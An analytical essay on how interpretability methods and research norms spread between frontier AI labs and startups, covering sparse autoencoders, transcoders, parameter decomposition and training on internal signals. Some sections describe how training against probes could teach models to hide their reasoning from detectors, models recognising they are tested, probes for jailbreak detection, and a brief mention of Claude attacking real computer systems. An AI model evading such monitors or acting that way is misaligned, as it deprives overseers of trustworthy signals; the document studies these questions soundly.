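If Song and colleagues' results carry over to AI, an outside interpretability researcher would influence Anthropic's interpretability team less than most other groups, because her specialty is the team's core work and the team has its own ways of doing it. She should have more effect on a group that trains or monitors models and has no interpretability specialist. By the same reasoning, Neil Chowdhury's knowledge of safety work at OpenAI may have been more useful to Transluce, whose founders came from universities, than it would have been to another lab.

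Collins's laser example suggests that the method should also be young enough that its practitioners haven't yet worked out which details matter. Parameter decomposition fits better than ordinary sparse autoencoders, which have plenty of published recipes and code. Stefan Heimersheim had worked on parameter decomposition before he joined Google DeepMind. If nobody there was working on it when he arrived, he was more likely to change something through that method than through the interpretability skills he shared with his new colleagues.

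Even so, hiring a researcher will most likely change her own work and that of a few people near her. If she keeps publishing about her favorite method under the lab's name, outsiders might conclude that the lab has adopted it. A lab document that uses the method but doesn't list her as an author would be better evidence of adoption. Her rank would also matter, though patent data don't capture it, because a team leader such as Neel Nanda could change the work of a whole team.

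What happens after a new hire leaves is even more revealing. Singh and Agrawal quote a warning from Herbert Simon, who studied how organizations make decisions, that what an organization has learned depends on what people leave behind when they go. OpenAI's dismissal of Mikita Balesni, who had come from Apollo, is an accidental test of this. If OpenAI drops the kind of monitoring he worked on, he and the two colleagues it dismissed with him probably held most of that knowledge. If the monitoring continues, he may have passed it on, unless others at OpenAI were doing the same work before he came.

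### When a lab should gain from a departure

Reverse transfer matters here because all the known moves between the labs and the two startups went from lab to startup. If former employers learn from people who leave, OpenAI and Google DeepMind could have gained from Goodfire without hiring anyone from it. The absence of known moves into the labs would then be weaker evidence against the claim that people are the main channel of influence, but the claim would have changed to one about researchers who leave labs and stay in touch.

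Corredoira and Rosenkopf's results suggest that Google DeepMind, based in London, should have learned more through Tom McGrath's departure than OpenAI did through Nick Cammarata's. OpenAI and Goodfire are in the same city, so their researchers can also hear about each other's work socially. Yet the best anecdote involves OpenAI. Sam Altman's interest in Cammarata's work, together with OpenAI's talks with Goodfire, looks a lot like a former employer paying attention to a startup because it knows someone there. But OpenAI's security breaches would have been reason enough to contact an interpretability company.

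### How far lasers and patents resemble AI

AI researchers publish quickly and often release their code. A physicist who read about the TEA laser still had to build one, and a lead of the wrong length could stop it from working. Released code specifies most details of this kind, and people can run it without knowing why those details matter. Tacit knowledge should therefore matter less for using a finished AI tool than it did for building the laser. It should matter more for choosing what to try next, because a lab can't download that judgment.

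Even in Collins's case, good documentation didn't remove the need for contact. One later article on the laser included scale drawings, electrical layouts and manufacturers' part numbers. An American laboratory began by telephoning the authors to ask whether the tolerances were correct. After the call, its staff decided to make the electrodes from a different material. Engineers at a lab who want to run an outside group's code on a much larger private model will have similar questions, and an email may be enough to answer them.

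A lab's expertise may reduce its need to hire, but its experts could still miss something in a new kind of method. A team that has studied interpretability for years can read a new paper critically and fill in what it leaves out. Corredoira and Rosenkopf controlled for something similar, on the theory that a firm learns more easily from others when it already knows a lot about the subject. But many of the physicists who failed to build a TEA laser had worked on other lasers, and they still overlooked the capacitor lead because it hadn't mattered before.

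Outside organizations probably learn more about the labs through hiring than the labs learn about them, even if equal numbers move each way, because the labs keep more secret. A researcher who leaves OpenAI knows about models and training methods that OpenAI has never described in public, so even a fairly ordinary employee may have something new to tell a startup, within the limits of her confidentiality agreement. A lab that hires from Transluce, which set out to build its tools in the open, would mostly gain the researcher's judgment, skill and knowledge of what failed.

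In the patents that Singh and Agrawal studied, a recruit's old ideas stayed useful for eight years or more, but an interpretability method can go from fashionable to doubtful within a year, as sparse autoencoders did. A recruit who arrives with a single technique may therefore have little to offer after a couple of model releases. Her judgment about experiments should last longer, but citations are a poor way to detect it, because good judgment often means deciding not to do something.

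None of these studies covers AI researchers. Someone could adapt Singh and Agrawal's design by counting how often a lab's papers cited a recruit's earlier work before and after she arrived, excluding papers she helped to write. That would separate her own output from her colleagues' learning, but it would miss any change the lab didn't publish. A bigger obstacle is that only two moves from outside organizations into the labs are documented, so an average would mean very little. Following individual methods from their inventors into the labs is likely to reveal more.

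## Which interpretability methods reached the labs with the people who made them?

There is no documented case of a frontier lab adopting an interpretability method because it had hired one of the method's outside inventors. The closest case is Anthropic's hiring of Hoagy Cunningham, who had helped develop sparse autoencoders elsewhere, but Anthropic was already using them before he arrived. Some inventors of other methods took them to Goodfire or Transluce rather than to a frontier lab.

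### A test with three dates

Three dates help to show whether hiring brought a method into a lab: when an outside group published it, when one of the authors joined the lab, and when the lab first used it. If the lab was using the method before the author arrived, hiring her didn't cause the adoption, though she may have improved the method or helped more teams to use it. If she arrived first, the gaps between the dates help to show whether the lab needed her to adopt it. For example, it probably did if it had ignored the paper for two years and took up the method a month after hiring her, but probably didn't if it took up the method within weeks of publication.

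Outsiders seldom know exactly when a lab started using a method or when a researcher joined. Papers give only the latest possible dates, since work on the method may have started long before the lab's first paper on it, and the researcher may have joined before appearing on an author list. Evidence that the researcher still worked elsewhere when the lab was already using the method would rule out the hire as the cause. Confirming that the hire was the cause is harder, because the lab may have been trying the method in private before she came.

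The test also tracks only a method's authors. Someone who had read an early draft, or had worked on the same problem at a university, could also bring the idea to a lab. This matters because interpretability is a small field. Goodfire's chief executive, Eric Ho, guessed in the company's 2025 essay *On Optimism for Interpretability* that fewer than 150 people in the world worked on interpretability full-time.

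### How sparse autoencoders reached Anthropic

The outside work on sparse autoencoders began with a problem that Anthropic had publicized. In 2022 Anthropic's researchers published experiments on superposition, in which a network packs many concepts into few neurons, and listed three ways to deal with it. One was dictionary learning, an older family of methods that rebuilds data from a few directions in a long learned list. A sparse autoencoder is a simple form of dictionary learning that needs little compute.

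Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge took up that option at Conjecture and published early results in December 2022. As Conjecture's *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* describes, they made artificial data for which they knew the right answer. They chose a set of random directions, twice as many as the data had dimensions, and mixed a few of them at a time. Then they trained an autoencoder on the mixtures and checked whether it had found the original directions. For each true direction g, they looked for the learned direction d that pointed most nearly the same way, and averaged the results:

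recovery = average over g of [ max over d of cos(g, d) ]

A score of 1 means the autoencoder found every direction exactly. The researchers had thought it might rebuild the mixtures well from the wrong directions, but it recovered the true ones almost completely across a nearly tenfold range of the sparsity penalty λ, and with up to eight times as many learned directions as true ones. The results from a small language model differed so much from the artificial case that the researchers couldn't tell whether the method had worked there. *A small update to the Sparse Coding interim research report* followed as only a set of slides, and describes itself as "very small and scrappy" because there had been little time for the project.

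Other researchers repeated the experiment on artificial data in *[Replication] Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models* and published their code, because Conjecture's was proprietary. They thanked Sharkey for answering questions and mentioned that Trenton Bricken had replicated the result at Anthropic. Bricken had commented on Conjecture's report before it came out, but the acknowledgment doesn't give his employer. If he joined Anthropic after commenting, he may have brought the idea with him as a reader of the work, which the dating test would miss.

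The next outside paper, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023), showed that the method was useful on real language models. The five researchers, including Sharkey, listed their affiliations as EleutherAI (a nonprofit research group), MATS, the Bristol AI Safety Centre and Apollo Research. They trained autoencoders on two small public models, the larger with 410 million parameters. The resulting features were easier to describe than individual neurons or the output of older statistical methods, but this advantage shrank in later layers and almost disappeared in the last one. The researchers could also change which name a model used to complete a sentence about Alice and Bob by editing fewer features than an older method required.

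That paper appeared in September 2023. On October 4, Anthropic published its own, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), which studied a much simpler language model, with one layer and 512 neurons, in far more detail. The researchers trained autoencoders on 8 billion samples of the model's activity, the largest with 131,072 features. They found that more training data made the features sharper, and that restarting features that had stopped activating improved results. Features from one model tended to have close matches in a second model trained from a different random start, with a median correlation of 0.72, against 0.46 for neurons. An appendix gave advice on training, so the paper passed on some of the know-how that a new hire might otherwise have brought.

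### Did hiring Cunningham change anything?

Anthropic had adopted sparse autoencoders before Cunningham joined.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2022 | Anthropic suggests dictionary learning as one answer to superposition |
| December 2022 | Sharkey, Braun and Millidge publish their result at Conjecture |
| Before October 2023 | Bricken repeats it at Anthropic |
| September 2023 | Cunningham and four others publish from outside the labs |
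| October 2023 | Anthropic publishes *Towards Monosemanticity* |
| By May 2024 | Cunningham is working at Anthropic |

Cunningham isn't listed as an author on Anthropic's October 2023 paper, but he is on its *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, May 21, 2024), so he probably joined between the two. An earlier date in 2023 would hardly change the verdict, since Anthropic's experiments on 8 billion samples must have taken months. At least three researchers, Cunningham, Stefan Heimersheim and Mikita Balesni, went from nonprofits or training programs to frontier labs. None of the three Conjecture authors is known to have joined one.

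Parallel invention best explains the timing, with some influence from Conjecture's report. Bricken and colleagues describe Cunningham's work as a parallel investigation, prompted by Anthropic's own 2022 paper. They also write that Sharkey's group "deserve credit for focusing on dictionary learning", and especially on sparse autoencoders, while Anthropic was exploring several approaches. Anthropic tried and rejected models designed to avoid superposition, and tried more elaborate kinds of dictionary learning before settling on an autoencoder similar to Sharkey's. Anthropic would probably have reached this method without him, but perhaps some months later.

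Hiring Cunningham could still have affected how Anthropic used the method. In October 2023, Anthropic applied its autoencoder to the activity of neurons within a layer. By May 2024, it was applying the method to the residual stream in the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet. The residual stream is a running total to which each layer adds its output. Cunningham had mainly studied it in the paper he wrote outside Anthropic. But Anthropic's researchers had mentioned that option in 2023, and *Scaling Monosemanticity* gives a technical reason for choosing it. A model may spread one feature over several layers, and the residual stream adds those pieces together. Cunningham may have argued for the change, or his colleagues may have chosen it before he arrived.

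The larger autoencoders found features that mattered for safety, including one that was active on scam emails. Claude normally refused to write an email asking a stranger for money, but it wrote one when the researchers set that feature to ten times its usual maximum. This showed that the feature could influence the model's behavior, though it didn't give Anthropic a ready-made safety tool.

The other labs took up sparse autoencoders later, when work on the method had already been published. In a 2024 progress update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team named scaling them to larger models as one of its two main goals, and wrote that Anthropic's monthly updates had inspired the format. OpenAI applied the method to GPT-4 the same year. Published work is enough to explain both cases, since there is no sign that either lab had first hired someone who had developed the method elsewhere. Neel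 Nanda may have helped at Google DeepMind. He had co-authored Anthropic's 2022 paper on making neurons easier to interpret, so he already knew the problem that autoencoders were meant to solve.

Goodfire took most of its training recipe from Anthropic's published work, which did not require any Anthropic employee to change jobs. For *Understanding and Steering Llama 3*, Goodfire's researchers tuned the sparsity penalty themselves and otherwise used the settings in Anthropic's April 2024 bulletin, which also advertised interpretability jobs at Anthropic. The researchers called their choices conservative.

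### Google DeepMind's negative results

By 2025, Google DeepMind's team wanted to know whether autoencoders could do anything practical better than simpler methods. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues chose the task of detecting harmful requests to a chatbot, including requests disguised by jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. They compared autoencoders with linear probes. A linear probe multiplies each number in the model's internal activity x by a learned weight, adds up the results and raises an alarm if the total passes a threshold:

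w · x > b

The probe learns its weights w and threshold b from labeled examples of harmful and harmless requests. The autoencoder version works the same way but replaces x with a few entries of f, the autoencoder's list of features. Smith and colleagues expected this to help with unfamiliar jailbreaks, because a probe limited to a few meaningful features should be less likely to learn accidental patterns in the training examples.

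They trained the probes on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from different sources, with jailbreaks absent from the training data. The ordinary linear probes were almost perfect, even on the test examples. A probe that used a single autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training data. Probes that used about 20 features could, but they did clearly worse than the linear probes on the new jailbreaks. Training the autoencoder further on chatbot conversations closed only about half the gap.

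The researchers also trained linear probes on x̂, the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activity, instead of on the activity itself. These probes did worse on unfamiliar examples too, which suggests that some of the trouble came from the autoencoder losing information about harmful intent. A safety monitor needs that information, and an autoencoder can lose it even when it reconstructs most of the activity.

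The autoencoders did help to clean up the data. Using them, Smith and colleagues found that harmful and harmless examples differed in irrelevant ways, such as whether a prompt ended in brackets, and corrected this before the main comparison. This made the comparison slightly unfair to autoencoders, because the linear probes benefited from the correction. But the team thought they could have found the same faults without autoencoders, given more time.

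The team then gave basic research on autoencoders a lower priority, while keeping them as a tool. It did so partly because of its own experiment and partly because other groups had published disappointing results on steering models and making them forget dangerous knowledge. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simple methods could match autoencoders at several tasks, including spotting faults in data. Two of Google DeepMind's own researchers, Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan, co-wrote that paper, so it wasn't purely an outside influence. The lab didn't have to hire the people who wrote the other papers to act on their results.

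### Autoencoders in 2026

The evidence that autoencoders don't reliably find a model's true concepts has become stronger. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested them on artificial data whose true features were known, as Conjecture had in 2022. The autoencoders recovered only 9% of those features while accounting for 71% of the variation in the data. Conjecture's had recovered nearly all of them, so the result depends heavily on the artificial data used. On real models, autoencoders with some parts fixed at random values produced features about as interpretable as those from fully trained ones.

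Anthropic still uses autoencoders in its safety work. In June 2026, its researchers described them as a valuable tool for studying safety-relevant behavior. The researchers find a conversation in which Claude did something worrying, identify the features that were active, and search other conversations for the same features. Some of these features correspond to distress, or to Claude's awareness that it is being tested. Anthropic used autoencoders this way for the safety document that accompanied Claude Opus 4.6.

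The method is cumbersome, though, because a short conversation can produce millions of feature activations, many of them about grammar or particular words. Researchers in the Anthropic Fellows Program tried averaging the model's activity over a whole turn of conversation before training the autoencoder. A Claude model judging the results preferred the averaged features as a description of the whole turn 77% of the time. But it picked the right turn from ten candidates only 74% of the time using the averaged features, compared with 95% using ordinary ones.

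Google DeepMind's team kept moving toward simpler methods. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a December talk, Nanda (2025) pointed to Anthropic's research on a Claude model that could tell when it was being tested. In that research, simple steering, which adds a chosen direction to the model's internal activity, had worked better than more complex methods. Two labs with access to the same papers had thus given autoencoders different roles in their work.

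### Transcoders and circuit tracing

An autoencoder can show that two features are active in different layers, but not how one leads to the other, because the model's own neurons do the work in between. A transcoder stands in for those neurons. It receives the same input x as a layer of neurons and learns to predict the layer's output, using only a few active features at a time. Training minimizes

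‖MLP(x) − T(x)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where MLP(x) is the real layer's output, T(x) is the transcoder's prediction, and z is its list of feature activations. The only change from the autoencoder's formula is the target, which is now the layer's output.

In exchange, researchers can calculate directly how much an earlier feature i contributes to a later feature j:

contribution = zᵢ × (dᵢ · eⱼ)

Here zᵢ is how active the earlier feature is on a given text, dᵢ is the direction it adds to the residual stream, and eⱼ is the direction the later feature responds to. The product dᵢ · eⱼ depends only on the trained weights, so it is the same for every text. A similar calculation shows which words turn a feature on. For one feature in GPT-2, the top results were word endings such as "owsky", "kowski" and "chenko", so the researchers could identify it as a detector of mostly Polish surnames without looking at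 example texts.

In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) developed the transcoder method and tested it on models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. In a blind comparison, they could interpret 41 of 50 transcoder features and 38 of 50 autoencoder features. Jacob Dunefsky was at Yale and Philippe Chlenski at Columbia, but the idea had come partly from Anthropic. Dunefsky and colleagues credit two earlier groups with proposing it, one of them led by Anthropic's Adly Templeton, and thank Joshua Batson, also of Anthropic, for the conversation that inspired their work.

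Anthropic built its own version for circuit tracing and published it in 2025. It uses cross-layer transcoders, whose features read from one layer and can add to the output of every later one. A single feature can therefore replace a series of near-copies in successive layers. Researchers use these features to draw a graph of the steps that lead from a prompt to an answer. Anthropic's team checked the graphs by removing features one at a time and comparing the effects on other features with the graphs' predictions. The correlation was 0.72 over 20 prompts, so the graphs were a useful but incomplete account of the model.

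According to the dating test, hiring the inventors played no role. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* reproduces the author list of one of Anthropic's two main papers on circuit tracing, which does not include Dunefsky, Chlenski or Nanda. University researchers picked up an idea from Anthropic through papers and conversation, and Anthropic then extended the resulting method.

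The list does include people whom Anthropic recruited from elsewhere, such as Cunningham and Wes Gurnee. Gurnee studied superposition under Nanda and completed a PhD at MIT before joining Anthropic, according to MATS's *Wes Gurnee*. He now works on extracting circuits from large models. He and Cunningham may have made circuit tracing better or faster, though neither invented transcoders. Labs may often hire for skill in a general area instead of for one method, and a test that tracks individual methods will miss most of that hiring.

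Circuit tracing then spread from Anthropic to other organizations without any hiring. Lin (2025) reports in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* that Anthropic open-sourced its tools and spent considerable time helping others use them. Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, EleutherAI and Decode Research then studied the method together. Four teams divided the work of training and comparing eleven kinds of transcoder. Goodfire also tested cross-layer transcoders on GPT-2, using a task whose mechanism researchers already understood.

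### Automated descriptions of neurons

Nobody can label millions of neurons or features by hand, so in 2023 OpenAI's researchers used GPT-4 to do it. Cunningham and colleagues, who used the method that same year, explain the steps. A language model reads passages on which a neuron or feature is active and describes what they have in common. Using only that description, the model then predicts how active it will be on other passages. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activity.

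The scores can be uneven. Among the first five features from one of Cunningham's autoencoders, the description "legal terms and court case references" scored 0.19, while a description about the letter W scored 0.55. One description scored −0.11, which is worse than having no description. The method also worked poorly on features that depend on the previous or next word instead of the current one. Still, it let a small outside team measure thousands of features without recruiting anyone from OpenAI.

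Transluce made automated description a central part of its first tools in 2024. Its launch letter describes a plan to train AI agents to explain the internal workings of other AI systems, because human effort alone couldn't keep up. No author of OpenAI's paper is known to have joined Transluce, although the plan looks like a direct continuation of OpenAI's project. Neil Chowdhury came to Transluce from OpenAI, but he wasn't an author of the paper.

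More likely, Sarah Schwettmann brought her own earlier version to Transluce. In 2021, while at MIT, she co-wrote a paper on describing parts of image-recognition networks in ordinary language. OpenAI's version used a stronger model, worked on text and had a convenient way to score descriptions, all of which Transluce could learn from OpenAI's paper. So the idea probably reached Transluce both through publication and with a founder who had worked on it at a university.

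Nick Cammarata, who co-wrote OpenAI's paper, went to Goodfire, and his co-author Dan Mossing went to Anthropic. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) lists two other co-authors, Jeff Wu at Anthropic and William Saunders at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. If they took practical knowledge of the method with them, some of it went to a startup and some to a competing lab. Goodfire lists automated feature interpretation among the research directions that its staff helped to pioneer. Cammarata's arrival is consistent with that claim, but the method had been public for at least a year before he joined, so Goodfire could have used it without him.

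### From AlphaZero to biology

The clearest transfer from a lab to a startup involves extracting knowledge from models that outperform people at something. Tom McGrath had studied the chess program AlphaZero at DeepMind. To look for a familiar idea in such a model, like king safety, researchers can train a linear probe to predict it from the model's internal activity. To look for an unfamiliar one, they can search for a direction that separates the activity behind moves the model selects from the activity behind moves it rejects. They then have to work out what that direction means, perhaps with help from chess experts.

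Goodfire applies the same general approach to scientific models. Its researchers recovered a species' position on the tree of life from the internal activity of the DNA model Evo 2. Biologists already knew the tree, so the researchers could check their answer against it. Ho argues that this makes scientific models good for testing interpretability methods, since measurements of the physical world can show whether an interpretation is right. The larger hope is to find something in the model that biologists don't know yet.

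McGrath's move is a good explanation for this transfer, since he co-founded Goodfire before the work on Evo 2. Linear probes were already well known, so Goodfire didn't need him for the basic technique. His experience would have been more useful for choosing the problem and judging whether an apparent discovery was real. This case supports the idea that people take methods with them when they move, but it doesn't show that they bring them into labs, because the method went from Google DeepMind to Goodfire.

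### Parameter decomposition

Parameter decomposition offers the best chance of seeing an outside method arrive at a lab with one of its developers. The method splits up a model's weights, which stay fixed after training, instead of its activity, which changes with every text. If a layer multiplies its input by a table of weights W, the method looks for simpler tables that add up to it:

W = W₁ + W₂ + … + Wₙ

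Many sets of tables would satisfy that equation, but most would be meaningless. Researchers therefore also look for parts that the model needs only occasionally, so that on any one input most of them could be removed without changing the answer. A part that matters only for closing brackets, for example, would be a candidate for the mechanism that closes brackets.

This method moved with its developers between two organizations outside the labs. In January 2025, Sharkey, Lucius Bushnaq and Heimersheim were all at Apollo, where they had worked on it. By late June, Goodfire, where Sharkey now works, was publishing on it. The gap was at most five months and the leading researcher was the same, so the move of people explains Goodfire's work on the method much better than Goodfire having read a paper.

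No frontier lab is known to use parameter decomposition yet. Apollo worked on the method before Heimersheim joined Google DeepMind in 2026, which gives two of the three dates. The third will be when Google DeepMind first experiments with the method, if it does.

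## Do norms and working relationships move with people too?

When people change jobs, they seem to keep their working relationships more reliably than they spread norms. In 2026 an OpenAI employee heard about new findings at Goodfire directly from Nick Cammarata, who once worked at OpenAI, and OpenAI's leaders discussed buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. But experimental results and the labs' own needs explain the labs' positions on two of the most disputed norms in interpretability better than staff moves do.

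### What it takes to carry a norm

A norm is a shared view of what researchers should or should not do. Suppose a researcher argues in public that nobody should use interpretability tools in training, then joins a lab that uses them, and the lab stops. That sequence would be good evidence that she brought the norm with her. The evidence would be weaker if she had first stated the view after joining, since she might have picked it up from her new colleagues. If the lab had kept using the tools, she would have brought only her own opinion.

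Founders are hard to test this way because a new organization has no earlier practice to change. Tom McGrath started Goodfire to make interpretability "useful", as Contrary Research puts it, but he had no existing team to persuade.

### The case for training on internal signals

Researchers have mostly used interpretability tools to examine models that are already trained. In Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (February 2026), McGrath argued for using them during training. He writes that developers currently train a model, test it, adjust the data and train again, without seeing what each example teaches. He wants them to see this and choose what the model learns, an approach he calls intentional design.

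His toy example is a text in which a model does arithmetic while talking like a pirate. Training on many such texts improves the model's math and also makes it talk like a pirate. To estimate how the text would affect each feature i of a sparse autoencoder, Goodfire's researchers calculate

aᵢ = average over tokens t of [ fᵢ(t) × (dᵢ · g(t)) ]

where fᵢ(t) is how active the feature is at token t, dᵢ is the feature's direction in the model's internal activity, and g(t) is the gradient, which indicates how training would push that activity. The list for the pirate text also includes features for encouraging language and for phrases that begin with "So". A person, or another AI following written principles, could then keep the math and discard the rest.

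Deleting the pirate talk's directions from the gradient does not remove the behavior, because training on the data still reinforces it and the model learns another way to represent it. McGrath's rule is therefore not to fight backpropagation, the procedure that calculates the gradient. He says Goodfire has algorithms that follow this rule, though so far they can shape only relatively simple behaviors.

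The risk is clearest when developers train against a detector. Suppose a probe reads the model's internal activity x and gives a high score p(x) when the model is hallucinating. A developer could add that score to the ordinary training loss L and minimize

L + λp(x)

Training can lower p(x) by making the model hallucinate less or by changing x so that the probe no longer detects the hallucinations, and the gradient points toward whichever is easier.

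In its hallucination experiment, Goodfire ran the probe on a frozen copy of the model and used the probe's score as a reward. Changes to the internal activity of the model in training didn't affect the score, so that model could raise it only by changing what it wrote. McGrath reports that the method kept working over billions of tokens of training. To his surprise, the probe could still detect hallucinations in the trained model. This is encouraging, but hallucination is only one behavior, and a model might still learn to write false statements that the probe doesn't detect when run on the frozen copy.

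### The "most forbidden technique"

Critics of this kind of training call it the most forbidden technique. Longterm Wiki's *Zvi Mowshowitz* traces the principle to a March 2025 blog post by Mowshowitz, which drew on an OpenAI paper about monitoring models' written reasoning. Critics worry that if developers penalize a model for bad thoughts, it will learn to have the same thoughts in a form their detector misses. Mowshowitz extended the warning from written reasoning to interpretability tools in general.

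The main objection to Goodfire's plan is that developers need evidence they haven't trained on. If they train only on a model's behavior, they can still check its written reasoning and then its internal activity. If they train on the internal activity too and the bad behavior disappears, they can't easily tell whether the model has improved or is hiding something. One commenter who made this argument also predicted that labs would adopt any useful technique unless somebody had already shown that it caused this kind of hiding. That would wrongly put the burden of proof on people who doubt the technique is safe.

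McGrath proposes using different tools for training and testing. Tools used in training have to take little compute, so he suggests sparse autoencoders, transcoders and parameter decomposition. Before release, developers could use slower methods, such as AI agents that spend a long time investigating the model. He concedes that the tools may share assumptions, in which case a model that learned to evade one might evade others. He also writes that the scheme would need extensive testing before it was used in a frontier training run.

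A critic in *Goodfire and training on interpretability*, a 2026 forum discussion, doubts that choosing among labeled parts of the gradient solves the problem, because the pressure goes into any parts researchers can't interpret. Another participant offers human compassion as a counterexample. People feel good when they believe a distant friend is happy, so the brain's reward system apparently responds to a belief, and compassion doesn't wear off as people age. This suggests that rewarding internal states can work in principle, although evolution had a very long time to work out the details.

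In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026), Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind defends this research without endorsing its use in frontier models. He points out that all training optimizes an imperfect stand-in for good behavior. Researchers can test whether internal signals are a worse stand-in than written answers. He expects the least trouble when the model has another easy way to do well on its task. Training tends to take the easiest path, so the intervention only has to be harder to evade than the good alternative is to learn.

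Nanda worries more about probes that researchers keep retraining, for instance every 100 steps. Each new probe detects the model's latest way of representing the behavior, and training then pushes against that representation, so eventually no probe may work. Unfortunately, he thinks retraining would probably also make the technique more effective. He is less worried about using a probe's score as a reward without passing gradients through the probe. One commenter thinks that could be worse, because the model might learn to evade probes in general instead of just one.

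He also questioned whether interpretability is a good enough test to be worth protecting. He had no lie detector he trusted, and he considered interpretability's role in Anthropic's safety documents experimental. That argument has weakened since, because Anthropic's team now uses interpretability for monitoring and for investigating real incidents. A lab that relies more on these tools for safety has more to lose if training breaks them.

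### How the labs came to their views on training

Labs didn't need to hire anyone from Goodfire to learn about training on internal signals. Nanda had already worked on it, as had researchers in the Anthropic Fellows Program and at FAR.AI. Some of the ideas went from a lab to Goodfire. McGrath lists among his inspirations concept ablation fine-tuning, a method Nanda helped develop that removes unwanted concepts from a model's internal activity during training. The labs also have an older precedent in reward models, the networks that score a model's answers during training. Nanda notes that some of these are basically a linear probe on the network's last layer.

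The opposing norm spread through a lab's paper and a blogger's warning. Mikita Balesni's move from Apollo to OpenAI does not seem to explain its spread. He was known for work on monitoring written reasoning, but OpenAI had published its own results on the subject by March 2025, and there is no sign that he worked there by then.

McGrath's case is also unclear. No public statement from his time at DeepMind shows that he already favored training on internal signals, and his essay appeared about two years after he left. McGrath, who co-founded Google DeepMind's interpretability team, stayed in contact with people there and thanks Nanda, the team's current leader, among others, for comments on the essay. The two were therefore discussing this question while working at different companies. Their similar views could come from such conversations or from reading the same experiments.

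Outsiders can't tell whether any lab has trained a released model this way. Early in 2026, Nanda thought this was unlikely to happen soon because engineers avoid complicating a delicate and expensive training system. A commenter replied that the work would take a few days at most, and Nanda agreed that the version using only a reward would be easier than he had implied. If the commenter is right, the norm against it matters more, because technical difficulty won't stop a lab for long.

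### Full understanding or practical payoff

Interpretability researchers also disagree about whether to seek a full account of how a network works or build tools for particular problems. Google DeepMind favored practical tools in its "pragmatic" turn of December 2025, as did Anthropic when it changed its priorities a year later.

Nanda's career is evidence against the idea that people carry this norm from job to job. He helped lead his team at Google DeepMind away from the ambitious approach of Chris Olah's team at Anthropic.

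Disappointing results are a better explanation for the change. Google DeepMind's autoencoders had done worse than simple linear probes, and other groups were having similar trouble. According to Astral Codex Ten, researchers across the field gave up hope of finding one true technique, even if that technique was "actually understanding things". The change reached so many teams at once that no particular person had to bring it to them.

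Anthropic's shift came later, so an argument from Google DeepMind could have influenced it. Anyone at Anthropic could read Google DeepMind's December 2025 announcement. Arthur Conmy announced his move from Google DeepMind to Anthropic between that announcement and Anthropic's shift, but nothing links him to the interpretability team's change of priorities. In his account of that change, Jack Lindsey points to more pressing causes, namely Claude's unwritten reasoning and its attacks on real computer systems.

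McGrath is an odd case because he wanted interpretability to be useful before his old team turned to that goal. His 2026 essay comes close to the team's new position. He proposes judging interpretability by whether it helps training produce the desired result, and says researchers can make progress without understanding a model completely. He may have influenced former colleagues after he left, but the team's own failed experiment was reason enough for it to change course.

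Goodfire hasn't chosen between building practical tools and seeking a full understanding of models. In its February 2026 funding announcement, it promoted training and monitoring tools but also said it believed in basic research. A few months later, one of its researchers made the most ambitious case for full understanding in years.

### Cammarata's essay

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published on October 15, 2026, Cammarata argues that most neurons in modern language models have one main meaning that people can find. He had helped propose the opposing theory, superposition, which led researchers to build sparse autoencoders. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, he co-wrote an influential 2020 paper on the neurons of image models and later launched OpenAI's project to describe neurons automatically.

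The essay re-examines a famous neuron in an early image-recognition model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata looked for what the images had in common and concluded that the neuron detects V shapes. It also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes reduce its activation.

He thinks many neurons start with one meaning and grow related ones, a pattern he calls recursive generalization. His example, which Mowshowitz quotes in *I Can See Everything*, is a neuron that detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Another neuron, in a frontier model, responded mostly to "pr" but also to some encoded web addresses. When he decoded them, he found that they contained "pr" words.

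In a preliminary study of Qwen3-32B, a downloadable model, Cammarata and his colleagues counted the positive and negative sides of each neuron separately and called each side a pole. They estimated that about 90% of poles had one main job and another 7% had two related jobs. They didn't yet understand the remaining 2–4%.

The more useful comparison is with GPT-2 XL, because Cammarata had studied it before. In 2023, at OpenAI, he could interpret only 1.7% of its 307,200 neurons, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. He now thinks about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. The sample is large enough for this purpose, since the margin of error from sampling is roughly

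1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 500) ≈ 0.04

or four percentage points either way. The larger uncertainty is about what counts as one meaning. If the standard has become looser since 2023, part of the increase comes from that.

Dean Ball's *The Beauty of Something Grown* unintentionally shows the danger that a clever person can find a theme in almost any list. To explain Cammarata's approach, Ball invents a neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit and insulin, then reveals that all of them are produced in Italy. A stricter test would be to write down the proposed meaning first and see how well it predicts the neuron's response to new examples.

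Nanda called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", and thought Cammarata's definition of a single meaning was too loose. He also doubted that researchers could be sure they had found everything a neuron does. This matters for safety because a neuron whose main function is harmless might still contribute to harmful behavior when certain other neurons are active. Cammarata called the language-model study preliminary and promised a technical companion paper.

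Some people at OpenAI were far more enthusiastic. Ball, whom Mowshowitz lists as working there, wrote that this might be one of the most important days in the history of deep learning. An employee who posts as Roon thought it might be remembered as a major moment in science. Another observer joked that OpenAI people outside interpretability were treating the essay like the second coming, while interpretability researchers, including Leo Gao, thought it was fine. Mowshowitz's own view was between these two.

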